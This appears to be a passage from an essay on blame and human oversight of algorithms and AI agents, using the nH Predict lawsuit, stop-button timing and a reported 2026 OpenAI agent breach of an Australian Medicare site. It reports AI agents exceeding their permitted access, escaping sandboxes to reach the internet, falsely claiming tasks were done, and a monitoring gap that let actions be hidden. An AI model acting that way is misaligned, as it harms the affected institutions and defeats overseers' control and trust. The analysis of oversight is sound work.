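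In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of physical therapy, and his family spent roughly $150,000 on his care over the following year, until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used an algorithm's estimates to override doctors, and that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

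UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. Even if the 90% figure is right, wrong decisions are probably overrepresented among appeals, so it isn't the error rate for all denials. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would leave many denials unchecked.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, on the day of the lawsuit, that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If that is true, the reviewers, like the Robodebt staff, had a target that discouraged them from overriding the estimate.

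A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the denials.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families could try to prove that the company had broken its promise by letting an algorithm decide. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so Tunheim made no finding about how the reviewers worked or why Lokken lost his coverage.

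The families sued the companies, not the reviewing doctors, which makes this an unusual crumple zone. The doctors' involvement protects the company if it shows that a human really decided. But if a court accepted that defence without asking how much time and freedom the doctors had, any wrong decision would be treated as a doctor's mistake.

### When it is fair to blame the nearest person

How much blame the nearest person deserves depends largely on what an attentive person in her place could have done. An attentive driver in Vasquez's seat would probably have saved Herzberg's life. If the reporting about nH Predict is right, a conscientious case manager could have defended a few patients, at some risk to her job, but not all of them. The triage nurse could have done even less, because no doctor was free to sign a change.

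There is still a reason to leave some blame with her. The nearest person is often the last one who can prevent the harm, and a driver who knew that her employer would always take the blame might watch the road less carefully. But the threat of punishment works best on things people choose to do, such as Vasquez's decision to have a show playing. If a driver's attention drifts involuntarily after three uneventful hours, a second operator would help her more than the prospect of prison.

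The order in which investigators ask questions also matters. Prosecutors cleared Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the company's safety failures, and charged Vasquez ten months after the report. A hospital that suspends its nurse the morning after a death, before anyone has read the software's logs or asked why she had forty seconds, similarly risks deciding who is to blame before it knows who could have prevented the death.

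## Can the people in charge stop the system?

Much of the case for blaming Vasquez is that an attentive driver could have stopped the car. It is harder to say who could stop an AI agent that takes thousands of steps while nobody is watching. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the company didn't find out until August.

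### What it takes to stop a machine

To stop a machine from doing harm, someone has to notice the problem in time, have the authority to act, and have a working way to halt the machine. Someone also has to be able to undo what the machine has done, since it has usually done something by then. This leaves aside whether shutting the machine down could wrong it.

Any of these can fail even when the others are in place. The Therac-25 operator had grown so used to error messages that she dismissed the one that mattered. Some Polish job advisers had an override but no permission to use it. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that government agencies should settle such questions before they deploy a system, and that someone must have the power to suspend it and accept responsibility when it goes wrong.

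The stop mechanism can fail too. The EU's AI Act will require a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, but stopping one program doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. In September 2026 OpenAI used teams of agents to test its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. Shutting down the environment where such an agent began might not stop what it had started elsewhere.

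Undoing the damage is often the hardest part. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that people can't simply take back the results when agents delete databases, advise patients or write legal documents. A backup may restore the database, but nobody can withdraw advice that a patient has already followed.

### When one person can stop it and another must answer

Suppose the triage hospital also uses an agent to rearrange appointments. A technician on the night shift can halt it, while the medical director, who has to answer to patients for what it does, is asleep. The director would want to halt the agent at the first doubt. But if the hospital reprimands the technician for every false alarm, and she never has to face a patient whose operation the agent cancelled, she has good reason to wait until she is sure.

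The opposite arrangement is no better. If the hospital names the technician as the responsible person but requires her to get a manager's permission before stopping the system, she will be blamed for the time it takes to get it.

The technician and the director don't have to be the same person for the arrangement to be fair. The hospital could let the technician halt the agent without asking permission, promise not to punish honest false alarms, and have the director answer for that policy. The technician would then answer for whether she paid attention, and the director for whether that was enough. The agent would stop more often than necessary, and the director would have to defend that too.

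### Three hundred actions

Even a technician with full authority may be too slow. Suppose the appointments agent takes ten actions a second, and she needs thirty seconds to notice a fault and halt the agent. It will take 10 × 30 = 300 actions before it stops. If she needed only half the time, it would still take 150 actions. To limit it to ten, she would have to notice the fault and halt the agent within one second.

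Most of the 300 actions may not matter. For example, 297 might be changes to the hospital's calendar, which staff can restore from a copy, while the other three are messages wrongly telling patients that their operations have moved. If one of those patients has already eaten breakfast, the operation can't go ahead that morning, even if someone rings to apologise.

The hospital could require the technician to approve every message. But at ten actions a second, the agent takes 36,000 actions an hour, of which 360 are messages. If she needed thirty seconds to check each message, she would need three hours to check one hour of the agent's work.

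A short delay works better. If the hospital's system holds each message for a minute before sending it, a technician who halts the agent within thirty seconds can cancel all the wrong ones. The delay hardly affects patients. But it doesn't help much if she is slow to notice. After ten minutes the agent will have written 60 wrong messages, and only the last six will still be waiting.

The hospital can limit even that damage by barring the agent from any appointment in the next two days. The other 54 patients will still receive wrong messages, but none will be about tomorrow's operation, and staff will have time to ring everyone. This limit protects patients even if nobody notices the fault for hours, whereas the stop button depends on someone noticing it.

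The button is still necessary, because without it the errors would continue. It also needs careful design. If the technician halts the agent after it has cancelled an old appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment.

Medsker and Virmani use the term "execution velocity" for the problem of agents acting faster than human overseers can stop them. They count it among the reasons a failure can seem to be "everyone's and no one's". That description would excuse too much in the hospital's case. It may be unfair to blame the technician for the first 300 actions, but somebody decided how fast the agent would run, whether its messages would wait, and which appointments it could touch.

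### Limits set in advance

Baum, Kiener and their co-authors give the fullest philosophical account of this kind of control, which they call anticipatory oversight. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of a supervisor, who plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Because a fast agent leaves little time for monitoring, Baum and colleagues conclude that most of the supervisor's useful work moves to the planning and teaching beforehand and the learning afterwards. She still intervenes, but mainly under conditions she has set in advance, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a gradual drift in the agent's behaviour.

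The head of the research group, whose agent turned away most of her students through refusals that each seemed reasonable, may also find that it has forwarded an unpublished manuscript six times. Each message had a sensible reason, since the recipient had asked for the manuscript and worked in the field. Someone who checked the messages one by one might have approved them all, even though together they spread confidential work much further than she would have allowed.

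Writing the limits down doesn't make the agent follow them. Developers can train it to respond to the reasons behind its instructions, build checks into the software that selects its actions, or restrict from outside what it can reach. Baum and colleagues think these methods complement one another. Outside restrictions seem the most dependable in a fast-moving failure, because they don't rely on the agent understanding anything.

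Baum and colleagues accept the objection that nobody can foresee every case. For example, the head of the group may let her agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists, and then a longtime colleague who is working as a journalist writes to her. She could add an exception, but the next case would need another one, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation can count against it in the next. Baum and colleagues therefore treat the instructions as a draft. She can test them in simulated runs, inspect what the agent does in practice, and revise them repeatedly.

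This answers the objection for mistakes she can recover from. If the agent turns away the old colleague, she can apologise and change the instruction. If it deletes the only copy of her data, changing the instruction comes too late. Revising instructions therefore has to be combined with cruder limits, like the two-day rule at the hospital. Whoever wrote that rule didn't have to predict why the agent might move the wrong appointments, only that it might. But the same rule would also stop the agent from helping when a surgeon falls ill the night before an operation.

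Baum and colleagues also say who should answer for each kind of failure. The user is at fault if the instructions left out something her role required her to protect, or if she never read the record of what the agent did. The provider must answer if the instructions were good but the software couldn't incorporate them or didn't follow them. If the instructions and the user's supervision were both adequate and harm still occurred, she is answerable but not to blame.

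Luck still plays a part, because two people may be equally careful in writing instructions, yet only one may face a case that both missed. On this account, luck doesn't determine whether someone has to answer, but it can affect whether their answer will satisfy anyone.

A company could also produce all the right documents without controlling anything. Baum and colleagues admit that this can happen under their scheme if nobody enforces the instructions or learns from the inspections. They add that agents now in use don't seem to meet their conditions. In one study they cite, agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't, which would mislead anyone who inspected only the reports. They think people should put off using a high-risk agent until they can oversee it effectively.

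### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent got into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

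OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while searching billions of past agent runs, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

The government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

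A stop button would have made no difference here, because the agent had probably finished running by the time anyone noticed the breach. Limiting which websites the agent could reach might have prevented the breach without relying on anyone to notice a problem. To prevent further harm, OpenAI could restrict its agents, but only Services Australia could close the site, and it didn't know it had a reason to until OpenAI told it. The site stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and for at least 29 of those days OpenAI knew about the breach and the agency did not.

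### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Sending the email counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows how much Australia depended on the company's goodwill. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving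 its agents.

When asked why nobody had gone straight to a minister, Kwon said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact other technical staff. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports him saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, and that it recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

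This met most of Bovens's definition of accountability. Kwon explained the company's conduct, the committee asked questions, and its chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Others would decide whether OpenAI faced any consequences. The arrangement also resembles Kiener's suggestion that one person can take on the duty to answer for many. But a volunteer is useful only if he can find out what the others did and make them change it. A chief strategy officer is better placed to do that than the engineer who started the agent's run, though perhaps less so than the chief executive, who did not attend.

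### OpenAI stops its own training

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its models. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was also worried that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the slowdown on Astra may be the first time a leading developer has publicly held back a model for that reason.

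In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, for eleven days, and resumed on 1 October after fixing weaknesses and blocking internet access.

These pauses are evidence that a company can stop its own systems even when stopping is expensive. But both pauses came only after incidents had happened, and training on a company's own computers is easier to halt than an agent working on someone else's. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified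 this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The August announcement also included a rule for stopping individual runs. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent that took ten actions a second could take 36,000 in that hour. But the rule means that engineers don't have to prove something is wrong before they pause it.

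Fortune (2026) describes the same measure as an automatic pause, which would stop a run even if nobody answered the alert. By OpenAI's own description, the run seems to continue until somebody stops it. The difference matters because Baum and Laux's test is what happens if the person does nothing. Fortune reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, has built a system that automatically blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a human.

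### Acts that nobody chose

Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI chose to break into the Medicare site, and Kwon called the breach accidental. The company still explained itself, apologised and changed its practices, without first having to find a guilty employee or decide whether the agent had intentions. But its response was largely voluntary. According to Jose's Reuters report, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone of such a breach, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

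In September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). By November the federal police had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on a news aggregator, says this was because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't establish this, because the police never examined what the agent did.

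On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans a bill, due in 2027, that would create a regulator able to impose large penalties and make incident reporting compulsory. It will also consider a new crime of failure to prevent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company would be guilty if a model it had developed did harm and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

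Such a crime would let a court convict a company for an act that none of its employees chose. The court would still have to judge human conduct when deciding which steps were reasonable. By Bryson's standard, the penalty would also have to reach the people who control the company, and a large developer might treat a small fine as a business expense. Baum and colleagues give little guidance on this because they limit their account of anticipatory oversight to cases where a single person, not an institution, is in charge.

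Whether any individual is responsible is still an open question, because people made several choices that led to the breach or made it worse. Someone let an agent without the usual safeguards reach outside websites. Someone also decided to wait before telling Australia, or at least let the weeks pass. The delay is easier to judge, because avoiding it didn't require predicting what an agent might do. Kwon's remark about what "people were thinking" describes a group and doesn't identify who could have sent the email in August.

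The knowledge condition may also apply differently to the June breach and the September incident. In June, the people who ran OpenAI's tests could perhaps say they had never seen an agent do such a thing, but after Hugging Face, nobody responsible for keeping agents off the internet could say that.

The engineer who started the Medicare run may have had no more chance of catching the breach than the triage nurse had of catching the wrong ranking, because the run was one among billions. The people who decided which runs to monitor had more influence. OpenAI says it focused on the work it considered riskiest, so it didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. That may have been sensible given limited computing power. To judge that decision, an investigator would need to know what the people who made it had been told by June about the agents' behavior, and whether anyone had asked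 for wider monitoring and been refused.
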